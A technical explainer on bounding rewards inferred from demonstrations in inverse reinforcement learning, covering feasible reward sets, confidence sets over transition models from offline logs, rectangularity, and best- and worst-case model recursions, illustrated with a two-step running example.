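# Worst-case and best-case environment models for bounding the rewards inferred from demonstrations

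## What demonstrations leave open when the environment is partly unknown

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from demonstrated behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a person supplies the reward, a numerical score for each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. IRL starts with recordings of an expert, for example driving a car or flying a helicopter, and tries to infer which reward the expert was pursuing. Much of its practical appeal is that people are often better at showing what they want than at writing down a score for it. A recovered reward can also help explain the expert's choices, and it can train an agent in a changed environment where copying the expert's movements would fail.

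Demonstrations alone do not determine the reward. An action can only be judged against its alternatives, so evaluating a candidate reward requires knowing where the actions the expert did not take would have led, and recordings often don't show this. One response is to keep every model of the environment that is consistent with the data, find the best and worst of these for the agent, and use those two extremes to bound the possible rewards. The same method works when the reward is known and only the environment is uncertain, as in planning from old logs.

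### Decision processes and two kinds of data

The standard setting is a Markov decision process with a finite horizon. At each of $H$ time steps, the agent is in a state $s$, picks an action $a$, collects a reward $r_h(s,a)$ and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $p_h(s'|s,a)$. These probabilities make up the environment model, also called the transition model. "Markov" means that they depend only on the current state, action and time step. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state at each step. The return of a policy is its expected total reward from the starting distribution, and a policy is optimal for a reward if no other policy has a higher return.

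Two functions do most of the bookkeeping. The value function $V_h^\pi(s)$ is the expected reward still to come when the agent stands in state $s$ at step $h$ and follows $\pi$. The Q-function $Q_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The Bellman equation ties them together:

$$Q_h^\pi(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p_h(s'|s,a)\, V_{h+1}^\pi(s'),$$

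with $V$ equal to zero after the last step, so that one can work backwards from the end. The environment model sits inside the sum. It is needed for every action one wants to evaluate, including actions that nobody ever took.

An IRL problem consists of a decision process without its reward, plus demonstrations from an expert. Researchers usually assume that the expert's policy is optimal for some unknown reward, but some relax this assumption. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) is a recent attempt to do without it.

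How much the learner can find out about the environment depends on the setting. In the online setting, the learner can run experiments, either by querying any state and action or, with more limited access, by running whole trajectories from the start. In the offline setting, it has only a fixed log, which is usual when experiments could cause damage, such as crashing a helicopter. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) splits this log into two datasets. The expert dataset contains trajectories of the expert's policy and shows what the expert does. The behavioural dataset contains trajectories of a behavioural policy in the same environment and shows how the environment responds. The two policies may be identical, but an expert who always takes the same action in a given state reveals the effects of only that action there, so a more exploratory behavioural policy is useful.

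The behavioural policy's coverage is the set of state, action and time step triples that it visits with positive probability. A longer log gives better estimates of the transition probabilities for these triples, but no log, however long, contains data on triples outside the coverage.

### A two-step example

A small environment with horizon 2 shows what goes wrong. The agent starts in $s_0$, where action $a_1$ gives reward 0 and always leads to $s_1$. Action $a_2$ gives reward $-c$ and leads to $s_2$ with probability $q$, otherwise to $s_1$. At the second step, the reward is 1 in $s_2$ and 0 in $s_1$, whatever the agent does. The expert always plays $a_1$.

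Playing $a_1$ at the start earns 0 in total, and playing $a_2$ earns $q - c$ on average. So the expert is optimal exactly when $c \geq q$, meaning the penalty for the detour is at least the expected value of the prize.

The candidate reward specifies both the cost $c$ and the payoff at $s_2$, so anyone testing the candidate knows them. But the tester may know nothing about the probability $q$, which is a property of the environment.

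### Ambiguity in a known environment

Suppose first that $q$ is known and equals 0.5. Every $c$ from 0.5 upwards then explains the expert equally well, so more demonstrations cannot narrow the range. Ng and Russell (2000) addressed this ambiguity in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal and named degeneracy as a key issue. The set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because it makes every policy optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) credit Russell with noticing in 1998 that the reward is not identifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

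For a long time, researchers resolved this ambiguity by adding a rule for picking one reward, such as the largest margin over other policies or the highest entropy. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, instead studied what they call the feasible reward set, which contains all rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal in the true environment. Metelli (2024), in *Recent Advancements in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes this as postponing the selection of a reward. The ambiguity remains, but the learner has a well-defined target.

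The set has an explicit form. In the finite-horizon version that Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use, a reward is feasible exactly when one can write it as

$$r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) - \sum_{s'} p_h(s'|s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s') - A_h(s,a)\,\mathbb{1}[\text{expert never plays } a \text{ in } s \text{ at step } h],$$

where $V$ is any function that vanishes after the last step and $A$ is any function that is never negative. (They also keep rewards between −1 and 1.) To build a feasible reward, pick values $V$ for the states as you please and pay each action the expected drop in value that it causes. Then subtract a penalty of any size from the actions that the expert avoids.

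In the example, $V$ is 1 at $s_2$ and 0 at $s_0$ and $s_1$, so the formula gives $a_2$ a reward of $-q - A$. Setting this equal to $-c$ gives $A = c - q$, which is non-negative exactly when $c \geq q$, as before.

The formula also separates the two sources of ambiguity. One is the free choice of $V$ and $A$, which remains even when the environment is fully known. The size of the penalty is free because, as Metelli and colleagues pointed out in 2021, seeing an expert take an action shows that the action is optimal but not how bad the others are. The other source is uncertainty about the transition probabilities inside the sum, since a learner who does not know them cannot tell which rewards the formula produces.

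Extra demonstrations can reduce the first kind of ambiguity if they are collected under new conditions. For experts who also value some randomness in their own actions (entropy regularisation), Cao and colleagues show that demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determine the reward up to a constant. Such demonstrations are hard to collect, so Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, actively choose the environments. Their method first cycles through the available dynamics to get a reliable reward estimate, then picks the dynamics that most reduce the remaining uncertainty. Someone with only one log from one environment cannot use either approach.

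### What unknown dynamics add

Now let $q$ be unknown. The learner must keep every candidate that fits for some possible $q$, which means every $c \geq 0$ rather than only those with $c \geq q$. A reward with $c = 0.1$ fits the demonstrations if $a_2$ almost never reaches the prize, but not if it usually does.

Online, this second kind of ambiguity is only a matter of budget. Metelli and colleagues proved in 2023 that a learner who can query any state and action needs on the order of

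$$\frac{H^3 S A}{\epsilon^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + S\right)$$

samples to estimate the feasible set to accuracy $\epsilon$ with failure probability $\delta$, where $S$ and $A$ here count the states and actions. Sampling everything uniformly achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. It works because the feasible set moves smoothly with the environment. They measure the distance between two sets of rewards by the Hausdorff distance, the furthest one might have to travel from a reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other. If two problems differ by $\rho$, their feasible sets lie at most $2\rho/(1+\rho)$ apart. Here $\rho$ is the largest error over all triples, weighted by the number of steps remaining. The error adds up the absolute differences in transition probabilities, plus 1 if the two problems disagree on whether the expert ever plays the action.

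The smoothness requires that the learner not restrict the form of the reward. Suppose the reward may depend only on the state, and the expert's action reaches a state $s_+$ with probability slightly above one half, while the alternative action reaches it with probability exactly one half. The reward at $s_+$ must then be at least as high as the reward at the other outcome. If the expert's probability falls slightly below one half, the inequality reverses. The two feasible sets stay a distance of at least 1 apart, however small the change in probability. This is the largest distance possible, because the all-zero reward belongs to both sets and no permitted reward is further than 1 from it.

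Offline, the smoothness bound gives no information about an action that is missing from the log. In the running example, the models $q=0$ and $q=1$ differ by 2 in summed probabilities and two steps remain, so $\rho = 4$. The resulting bound on the distance is 8/5, which is no help because the distance can never exceed 1.

### Two definitions of the feasible set

There is a further gap in an offline log, this time about the expert. Metelli and colleagues' original definition requires the expert's policy to be optimal in every state. In the finite-horizon notation, a reward $r$ is feasible if, for all states, steps and actions,

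$$Q_h^{\pi^E}(s, \pi_h^E(s)) \geq Q_h^{\pi^E}(s,a),$$

where $\pi^E$ is the expert's policy, here one that plays a single action in each state. But nobody sees what the expert would do in a state that the expert never enters. Lazzati and colleagues replaced the requirement in 2024 with a weaker one: the expert's return from the starting distribution must equal the best achievable return,

$$J(\pi^E; r) = \max_\pi J(\pi; r).$$

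Every reward that is feasible in the every-state sense is also feasible from the start. The two sets of rewards are the same when the expert visits every state at every step.

A small change to the running example separates the every-state and start-based definitions. Suppose the candidate reward in $s_2$ is 1 for action $a_2$ and 0 for $a_1$. The expert's policy takes $a_1$ everywhere, which is suboptimal in $s_2$, so the every-state definition excludes this reward for any $c$. The start-based definition allows it as long as $c \geq q$, because trying to reach $s_2$ is then no better than following the expert's policy, even for an agent that would take $a_2$ there. A log of demonstrations contains the expert behavior needed to check the start-based condition, but not the expert's action in $s_2$, on which the every-state condition depends.

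Lazzati and colleagues show that, in general, the start-based definition requires the expert's action to be best only in the states the expert reaches. An agent trained on such a reward will do what the expert did in those states. It may act differently in other states, but it never reaches them in this environment. This weaker definition has a drawback when the reward is meant for a new environment, the use Metelli and colleagues had in mind in 2021, because the agent may well reach states where the definition doesn't require the expert's action to be best.

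The every-state definition is nearly useless for offline data. Suppose that at every step the behavioural policy never reaches at least one state. The expert could take any action in an unvisited state, so a reward is feasible regardless of what is missing from the log only if every action there is optimal under every transition model consistent with the log. If two of these actions lead to the same next state, they can be equally good only if their immediate rewards are equal. If they instead lead to different next states, those states must also have the same value. Since the next states were arbitrary, all states at the next step must have the same value.

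A learner who insists on certainty under the every-state definition is left with only the rewards that Lazzati and colleagues call "almost-constant". At each step from the second on, all the expert's actions and all actions in unvisited states earn the same reward, and the remaining actions earn no more than that. At the first step, the amount may vary with the starting state. These conditions don't depend on the actual transition probabilities, and they tell the learner almost nothing about what the expert wanted. The start-based definition is therefore the right one for logs, and "feasible" has that meaning from here on.

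### Why more data cannot settle the fit

Even the start-based definition leaves the trouble with $q$ in place. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, score a reward by its noncompatibility, the gap between the best achievable return and the expert's return under that reward. A feasible reward has a gap of zero. In the running example the expert earns 0 and the best policy earns whichever is larger, 0 or $q - c$, so the gap is $\max(0, q-c)$. They prove that no method can estimate this score offline in general, and the running example with $c = 0$ is enough for the proof. (In their version every action in $s_0$ pays 1 instead of 0. That raises every policy's return by 1 and leaves the gap unchanged.)

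Two environments may differ only in where $a_2$ leads. If $q = 0$, the action never reaches the prize, so the expert misses no reward and the noncompatibility is 0. If $q = 1$, the action always reaches the prize without penalty, and the noncompatibility is 1.

Let the expert and the behavioural policy both play $a_1$ everywhere. In both environments, every trajectory in each dataset then starts in $s_0$, moves to $s_1$ under $a_1$, and takes $a_1$ again. This holds even with infinitely many trajectories. A method that uses only the logs therefore receives the same input in both environments, so its output has the same distribution, even if the method is randomised.

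No output is less than 1/2 away from both 0 and 1. The probability of landing that close to 0 and the probability of landing that close to 1 therefore add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is at most 1/2. In the corresponding environment, the method is off by 1/2 or more with probability at least 1/2. For a different way of measuring the error, the error threshold of 1/2 becomes half the distance between the two true scores, and the first step follows from the triangle inequality. Lazzati and colleagues state the result for any metric, and also for experts whose behaviour is known to be suboptimal by some amount within a given range.

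The proof holds for any number of trajectories, so neither a bigger dataset nor a cleverer algorithm helps. It does require that nothing is known about $a_2$. If the behavioural policy had tried $a_2$ once in every thousand visits, $q$ could be learned from a long enough log. An outside assumption would also help, such as that $a_2$ reaches the prize at most a tenth of the time, but the conclusions would then depend on that assumption. The result also depends on the reward. With $c = 1$, the penalty for the detour equals the value of the prize, so the gap is zero for every $q$.

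Lazzati and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result for the feasible set itself, even when the learner is told the expert's full policy. The feasible set is still learnable, however, if the only missing triple involves a state at the first step and the process never starts in that state, because no policy can then reach the triple.

### What two bounds can still deliver

The learner cannot determine the score at $c = 0$ but can bound it. As $q$ runs from 0 to 1, the noncompatibility of a candidate with $c$ between 0 and 1 runs from 0 to $1 - c$. Both ends of that range depend only on the candidate reward, the expert's return, and the transition probabilities inside the coverage, all of which the learner has. A long enough log therefore determines both ends, even where it gives no information about the true value between them.

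The range is more useful for some candidate rewards than for others. At $c = 0$ it runs from 0 to 1, so we can say only that the reward may fit perfectly or badly. At $c = 0.9$ it runs from 0 to 0.1, so the expert loses very little even in the worst case, which is precise enough for many purposes. A candidate that adds 0.5 to the reward for $a_2$ instead of subtracting from it has a gap between 0.5 and 1.5. It is wrong in every environment consistent with the log, so the learner can discard it without finding out where $a_2$ leads. Applying the same reasoning to sets of rewards gives an inner (sub-feasible) set, in which every reward certainly fits, and an outer (super-feasible) set, which certainly contains every reward that fits.

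Requiring this certainty can exclude useful rewards. With $q$ entirely free, only candidates with $c \geq 1$ are guaranteed to fit, and these give the untried action an immediate penalty at least as large as the value of anything it might lead to. Lazzati and colleagues found that, in general, when the only data come from an expert whose behaviour never varies, a reward function guaranteed to fit cannot give an untaken action more immediate reward than the expert's action. This excludes any explanation in which the expert gives up an immediate gain for something later, and such explanations are a large part of the reason to infer a reward instead of copying the behaviour.

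Some data on the untried action quickly reduce this uncertainty. If the behavioural log contained enough attempts at $a_2$ to confine $q$ to between 0.2 and 0.5, a candidate with $c = 0.6$ would certainly fit, and one with $c = 0.1$ would certainly not. A candidate with $c = 0.3$ would remain undecided, with a noncompatibility of at most 0.2.

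## Deciding which environment models the data allow

Finding a range for $q$ from a log first requires specifying the consistent set, which contains every environment model that the data and the stated assumptions do not rule out. The bounds on the rewards can be false if this set omits the true environment. Including models that could have been ruled out does not invalidate the bounds, but it leaves more rewards undecided than necessary.

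### Unlimited data

Suppose first that the log is infinitely long, so that only the triples outside the coverage remain unknown. If $\mathcal{Z}$ is the coverage and $p$ the true model, the consistent set is

$$[p] = \{\,p' : p'_h(\cdot|s,a) = p_h(\cdot|s,a) \text{ for all } (s,a,h) \in \mathcal{Z}\,\}.$$

Lazzati and colleagues call this set the equivalence class of $p$. Its members agree on the covered triples and can differ on all others, so they all produce the same logs.

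Using a smaller class of environment models would be unsafe. Lazzati and colleagues prove that the sub-feasible and super-feasible reward sets built from the class of models the data allow are the tightest inner and outer sets learnable from the data. A larger inner set would include a reward under which the expert is suboptimal in some model of the class, and nobody could tell from the log whether that model is the true one.

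Outside the data's coverage, many environment models remain possible. The running example assumes that $a_2$ can lead only to $s_1$ or $s_2$, which cannot be checked against a log that lacks $a_2$. Without this assumption, $a_2$ might lead to some third state, and if a candidate reward assigns 5 to that state, its noncompatibility could be as high as $5 - c$. Ruling out destinations on physical grounds (a car does not jump to another road) can therefore narrow the bounds a lot.

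### Ranges from counts

A real log gives only counts. Suppose it shows that $a_2$ was tried 200 times and led to $s_2$ 50 times. Lazzati and colleagues' first algorithm, IRLO, takes the simplest approach, which is to treat the observed share, 0.25, as exact and leave only the untried actions free. IRLO approaches the right sets as the log grows, but it makes mistakes on a finite log. For example, it would list a candidate with $c = 0.27$ as certain to fit, although the expert is suboptimal under that candidate if $q$ is really 0.3. Their second algorithm, PIRLO (the P stands for "pessimistic"), keeps a margin around the estimates so that the set of allowed models contains the true one with high probability.

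Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives one such margin. After $n$ independent tries, the observed share differs from $q$ by $t$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this bound to 0.05 gives $t \approx 0.096$ for $n = 200$, so $q$ lies between about 0.154 and 0.346 with 95% confidence. At that confidence, a candidate with $c = 0.4$ fits and one with $c = 0.1$ does not.

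For more than two possible next states, researchers often measure the error by the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences over all next states. With $k$ possible next states, the true distribution satisfies

$$\|p_h(\cdot|s,a) - \hat p_h(\cdot|s,a)\|_1 \leq \sqrt{\frac{2\ln\left((2^k-2)/\delta\right)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\hat p$ is the observed share. The models within this distance form an L1 ball. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality as well, because the L1 distance is twice the largest error in the probability of any group of next states, and there are $2^k - 2$ groups to check. With two outcomes the radius is $\sqrt{2\ln(2/0.05)/200} \approx 0.192$. An error in $q$ counts twice, once for each next state, so this is the same interval as before. With ten possible next states the radius grows to about 0.315.

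These margins cover a single action in a single state. PIRLO needs one that holds for all visited triples at once, and it uses a radius of $\sqrt{2\beta/n}$ with

$$\beta = \ln\frac{4Z}{\delta} + (k-1)\ln\left(e\left(1+\frac{n}{k-1}\right)\right).$$

Here $Z$ is the number of visited triples and $k$ is the largest number of states the log contains at any one step. The bound also holds for all sample sizes simultaneously, so it remains valid if someone looks at the data before deciding whether to collect more. With four visited triples, the interval for $q$ widens to $[0.076, 0.424]$.

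Lazzati and colleagues derive this radius from a sharper bound on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\sum_{s'} \hat p_h(s'|s,a)\ln\frac{\hat p_h(s'|s,a)}{p_h(s'|s,a)} \leq \frac{\beta}{n},$$

using Pinsker's inequality, which says that the L1 distance is at most the square root of twice the KL divergence. The conversion loses precision, mostly for probabilities near 0 or 1. The KL bound also never gives zero probability to something that has happened, whereas an L1 ball may. The L1 ball's advantage is simplicity, since finding its best and worst members takes little more than sorting the next states by value.

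Another option is a separate interval for each next state. Li and Tsuchiya (2026), in *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs*, use a Bernstein-type interval, which makes the margin depend on the estimated probability itself:

$$|p'(s'|s,a) - \hat p(s'|s,a)| \leq \min\left\{2\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(s'|s,a)\,L}{n}} + \frac{14L}{3n},\; 1\right\}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{SAT}{\delta}.$$

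$S$, $A$ and $T$ are the numbers of states, actions and recorded episodes, and $n$ is set to 1 for an untried pair. The set contains the true model in all $T$ episodes with probability at least $1 - 4\delta$. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi, 2026) uses the same construction. Both papers use it to prove how well a learning agent does over many episodes. Large constants do little harm for that purpose, but they matter a great deal when the log is short.

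The table applies the four constructions to the running example, once for 50 successes in 200 tries and once for a much rarer outcome in a much longer log. It assumes four visited triples and twice as many episodes as tries of $a_2$.

| Construction (95% confidence) | $q$ after 50 of 200 | $q$ after 200 of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, for $a_2$ alone | 0.154 to 0.346 | 0.0004 to 0.0196 |
| L1 ball, as in PIRLO | 0.076 to 0.424 | 0 to 0.0304 |
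| KL set with the same $\beta$ | 0.123 to 0.416 | 0.0065 to 0.0146 |
| Bernstein-type interval | 0 to 0.780 | 0.0003 to 0.0197 |

The Bernstein-type interval is nearly useless on the short log. On the long log it is narrower than the L1 ball, which still includes a model where $a_2$ never reaches $s_2$, even though $a_2$ led there 200 times in that log. The KL set does well on both logs.

If nobody tried $a_2$, every construction allows $q$ to be anything from 0 to 1. A single try doesn't narrow this range under Hoeffding's inequality, because the margin is 1.36, which is wider than the range itself. Lazzati and colleagues point out that we can also treat rarely visited triples as unvisited, provided none of them are the expert's own. This loosens the final bounds, but the amount of data needed no longer depends on the rarest triple in the log.

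### What the expert's data add

The demonstrations also contain information about the environment. When the expert acts in a state, the next state is by definition one that the expert reaches. PIRLO therefore requires

$$p'_h(s'|s,\pi^E_h(s)) = 0$$

whenever the demonstrations include $s$ at step $h$ but never include $s'$ at step $h+1$.

Without the extra constraint, the margins would allow models in which the expert reaches states where its behavior was never observed. Suppose the log contains 200 tries of $a_1$, all of which led to $s_1$. PIRLO's L1 ball still includes models in which $a_1$ leads somewhere else 17% of the time, perhaps to such a state. The extra constraint removes those models.

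It also presumes that the demonstrations include every state the expert ever reaches. If the rarest of these turns up in a fraction $\rho$ of trajectories, then $\tau$ demonstrations miss it with probability $(1-\rho)^\tau$. Following this reasoning, Lazzati and colleagues show that roughly

$$\tau \geq \frac{\ln(4N/\delta)}{\ln\left(1/(1-\rho)\right)}$$

demonstrations are enough, where $N$ is the number of state and step combinations that the expert reaches. Suppose that $a_1$ really leads to $s_2$ once in a thousand times. With $N = 3$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula asks for about 5,500 demonstrations. A set of 300 would contain no visit to $s_2$ with probability 74%, and the constraint would then exclude the true environment. Since the learner doesn't know $\rho$, it cannot check from the formula alone whether it has enough.

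The two datasets can contradict each other. The behavioural log may contain a transition from the expert's action to a state that is missing from the demonstrations. Setting that transition's probability to zero moves the model away from the estimate by at least twice the transition's observed share. If that distance exceeds the L1 radius, no model is left in the set. Lazzati and colleagues fix this by excluding only next states that appear in neither dataset.

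### Treating states and actions separately

All these sets constrain each state and action on its own. The choice of probabilities for one pair doesn't affect which probabilities are allowed for another. This property is called (s,a)-rectangularity, and it means that the set is a product of smaller sets:

$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{s,a} \mathcal{P}_{s,a}.$$

In a finite-horizon problem with different probabilities at each step, the set $\mathcal{P}$ has one factor for each combination of state, action and step. The weaker condition of s-rectangularity, $\mathcal{P} = \prod_s \mathcal{P}_s$, separates the states but allows constraints that link the transition probabilities of different actions in the same state.

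*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example of why links between the transition probabilities of different actions matter. In one state, $a_1$ leads to a good outcome with probability $p$ and $a_2$ with probability $1-p$, where $p$ is either 0 or 1. An agent that picks each action half of the time gets the good outcome half of the time, whatever $p$ is. An (s,a)-rectangular set would drop the link and include a model in which both actions fail, so no policy could guarantee any chance of the good outcome.

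Rectangularity makes the extreme models easy to find. Working backwards from the last step, one picks the worst allowed probabilities in each state, and the set contains the model that combines these picks. Without rectangularity, the worst choice in one state may rule out the worst choice in another. Finding the worst-case model then requires weighing the two states by how often the policy visits them, which depends on that model.

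Finding the worst-case return of even a single fixed policy is NP-hard for general convex sets, so an efficient algorithm for all cases is unlikely to exist. Grand-Clément gives a proof, adapted from Joel Goh and co-authors. It starts from the classic hard problem of deciding whether a network of one-way roads contains a round trip that visits every town exactly once. Each town becomes a state with a single action. The agent starts in its home town, earns a reward of 1 whenever it is there and nothing elsewhere, and discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step.

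The allowed models move the agent only along existing roads, and the probabilities of all moves into any one town must add up to 1, which links the choices made for different states. The worst model delays each return home for as long as possible. With $n$ towns, the total discounted reward can fall to $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ only if there is a round trip that visits every town once. An efficient method for finding the worst case would therefore also decide whether such a trip exists. Special cases can still be easy. With ten candidate models, for example, one can evaluate the policy in each.

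Rectangularity overstates the uncertainty when transition probabilities vary together. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2023) describes a drone flying in wind. One way to build a consistent set is to sample many possible models and record the lowest and highest probability of each transition. But these separate ranges don't capture the fact that the wind may push the drone left into an obstacle or right into one, but is unlikely to do both.

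Suppose the drone passes an obstacle on its left and then another on its right. A wind to the left gives it a 30% chance of hitting the first and no chance of hitting the second, and a wind to the right does the reverse, so the chance of a crash is 30% in either wind. The rectangular set also includes a model with a 30% chance of hitting each obstacle, which raises the chance of a crash to $1 - 0.7^2 = 51\%$. The larger set still contains the true model, so the bounds remain valid, but they are looser than necessary.

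Some dependence can be kept without making the problem intractable. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, write each transition distribution as a weighted average of a few unknown distributions,

$$p(\cdot|s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^r u^i_{sa}\, w_i,$$

where the weights $u$ are known and each factor $w_i$ varies independently of the others. With one factor and two states, both states must have exactly the same probabilities. The smallest s-rectangular set containing these models would let them differ. In Goyal and Grand-Clement's experiments, policies planned for such factor sets did better under the estimated model than policies planned for s-rectangular ones. Someone has to supply the weights, however, and the factors themselves must be unrelated.

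Rickard and colleagues keep the sampled models as they are and look for a policy that works in all of them. They can then bound the probability that the policy fails its specification in a new model drawn from the same distribution, without knowing that distribution. The method suits a drone whose designers can simulate many wind conditions. It helps less when the only data are a log from one environment, because that log counts as a single sample.

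### A fixed model or a changing one

It also matters whether one unknown model holds throughout or the probabilities may change between visits. Suppose in Grand-Clément's example the agent returns to the same state every second step, forever, and $p$ never changes. A policy that ignores the past can guarantee the good outcome only half the time. A better policy tries one action, sees whether it worked, and then always uses the action that works. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for each good outcome, the first policy earns about 2.37 and the second about 4.29.

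If $p$ could change at every visit, the first observation would not help in choosing later actions, and no policy could guarantee more than 2.37. The advantage also disappears if the set includes $p = 1/2$, because both actions then work half of the time, so observing outcomes can't show which is better.

In a finite-horizon problem with separate probabilities for each step, a trajectory visits each triple of state, action and step at most once. If the set of models is also a product over triples, one outcome gives no information about the others, so it makes no difference within a trajectory whether the model was fixed in advance. It does matter if the learner assumes that the same probabilities apply at every step. This assumption lets the learner pool data, so that 20 tries at each of ten steps count as 200, but it also links the steps, so the set is no longer a product over triples. Letting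 each step's probabilities vary separately within the pooled range restores the product but makes the set larger.

Changes while the log is being recorded are a more serious problem. If $q$ was 0.1 for the first 100 tries of $a_2$ and 0.4 for the next 100, the expected number of successes is 50. With 50 successes, the interval is 0.154 to 0.346, which contains neither 0.1 nor 0.4.

### When states are too many to count

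Counting works only if the same states recur in the log. A car's exact position and speed practically never repeat, so nearly every state-action pair has been tried once or not at all, and a count-based set includes almost any environment model. Lazzati and colleagues prove their guarantees for finite state spaces and leave larger ones to future work.

To get further, the learner must assume that what happens in one situation gives information about others. Li and Tsuchiya, for example, extend their algorithm to environments whose transition probabilities are linear in a known set of features, with a limited number of unknown coefficients. Every observed transition then helps estimate the same coefficients. The guarantee still holds, but only if the features describe the environment correctly.

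A more general approach fixes a class $\mathcal{M}$ of possible models and keeps those that explain the log almost as well as the best one does:

$$\left\{p' \in \mathcal{M} : \sum_i \ln p'(s'_i|s_i,a_i) \geq \max_{p'' \in \mathcal{M}} \sum_i \ln p''(s'_i|s_i,a_i) - \beta\right\}.$$

The sums run over all recorded transitions. If a class of $M$ models includes the truth, setting $\beta = \ln(M/\delta)$ ensures that the set contains the true model with probability at least $1-\delta$. This is because the likelihood of a wrong model divided by that of the true one is at most 1 on average, so it exceeds $M/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta/M$. The KL sets are closely related, since for a single state-action pair the difference in log-likelihood between $\hat p$ and $p'$ is $n$ times their KL divergence.

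Such likelihood-based sets are usually not rectangular, because the same parameters affect many states, so finding their worst-case and best-case models may be hard. The guarantee also fails if the class leaves out the true model. For large neural networks, nobody can list all the models that fit the log well, and a $\beta$ large enough to be safe may rule out very few of them.

In practice, people often train an ensemble instead, fitting several neural networks to the same log from different random starting points, and treat these models as the consistent set. This is easy to do, but it gives no stated probability that the set contains the true model or anything close to it. The networks share their data and usually their design, so they can agree even where they have no data. For an action $a_2$ that nobody has tried, counting leaves $q$ anywhere between 0 and 1. An ensemble might put it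 between 0.05 and 0.15 just because $a_2$ resembles an action in the log, and a learner that relied on that range would accept a candidate with $c = 0.2$ as certain to fit.

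## Computing the best-case and worst-case models

A consistent set usually contains infinitely many models, so the learner cannot try them all. If the set is (s,a)-rectangular, the learner can instead pick the best or worst next-state distribution for one triple at a time, and each pick is a small calculation.

### Two recursions

Take a stated reward and a fixed policy $\pi$, and let $\mathcal{P}_{h,s,a}$ contain the next-state distributions that the data allow for action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. The procedure computes an upper and a lower version of the Q-function:

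$$Q_h^+(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \max_{p' \in \mathcal{P}_{h,s,a}} \sum_{s'} p'(s')\,V_{h+1}^+(s'),$$

$$Q_h^-(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \min_{p' \in \mathcal{P}_{h,s,a}} \sum_{s'} p'(s')\,V_{h+1}^-(s').$$

The upper and lower values of a state are the averages of the upper and lower action values over the policy's actions, $V_h^\pm(s) = \sum_a \pi_h(a|s)\,Q_h^\pm(s,a)$, and both are zero after the last step. Apart from the maximum and the minimum, this recursion is the ordinary Bellman equation.

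If the set contains the true model $p$, the two versions bracket the true values. The proof is by induction. After the last step all values are zero, so the claim holds there. Suppose it holds at step $h+1$. Then

$$\sum_{s'} p_h(s'|s,a)\,V_{h+1}^\pi(s') \;\leq\; \sum_{s'} p_h(s'|s,a)\,V_{h+1}^+(s') \;\leq\; \max_{p' \in \mathcal{P}_{h,s,a}} \sum_{s'} p'(s')\,V_{h+1}^+(s').$$

The first inequality holds because probabilities are never negative, and the second because the true distribution is one of the distributions we maximise over. Adding the reward gives $Q_h^\pi \leq Q_h^+$, and averaging over the policy's actions gives $V_h^\pi \leq V_h^+$. The proof of the lower bound is the same with the inequalities reversed.

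The upper value is also the tightest possible upper bound, because a rectangular set contains the model that combines all the maximising distributions, and the policy earns exactly $V^+$ under that model. This is the best-case model, and the minimising distributions form the worst-case model in the same way. For non-rectangular sets, running the recursions on the range for each triple still gives a valid bracket, but it may be too wide, as with the drone in the wind.

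The proof holds for any reward and policy. If the set contains the true model with probability 95%, the brackets are therefore correct for all rewards and policies at once with the same probability. This means we can test a thousand candidate rewards on one log without correcting for multiple tests.

In the running example, PIRLO's range for $q$ is 0.076 to 0.424. At the second step, $s_2$ is worth 1 and $s_1$ is worth 0 in every model. At the first step, a candidate with $c = 0.3$ gives $Q_1^+(s_0,a_2) = -0.3 + 0.424 = 0.124$ and $Q_1^-(s_0,a_2) = -0.3 + 0.076 = -0.224$. The detour could therefore be better or worse than the expert's action, which earns 0.

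### Picking one next-state distribution

Only the inner maximum and minimum depend on the type of set. They are easiest to compute for an untried triple, where any distribution is possible. The best distribution puts all probability on the next state with the highest $V_{h+1}^+$, and the worst puts it all on the next state with the lowest $V_{h+1}^-$. These two states are the same for every untried triple at a given step, so one only has to find them once per step.

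For an L1 ball of radius $b$ around the observed shares, the learner can move at most $b/2$ of probability, since the L1 distance counts every shift twice. Moving probability from one next state to another changes the expected value by the amount moved times the difference between their values. To get the best distribution, the learner therefore adds $b/2$ to the most valuable next state (or less, if that would take it above 1) and removes the same amount from the least valuable one. If the least valuable state has too little probability, the learner takes the rest from the next least valuable. To get the worst distribution, it does the reverse.

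Suppose that an action was tried 60 times and led to $x$ 6 times, $y$ 36 times and $z$ 18 times, and that these states are worth 1, 0.6 and 0. At 95% confidence for this one triple, the radius is $\sqrt{2\ln(6/0.05)/60} \approx 0.4$, so up to 0.2 of the probability can move between these states.

| | $x$ (worth 1) | $y$ (worth 0.6) | $z$ (worth 0) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed shares | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.46 |
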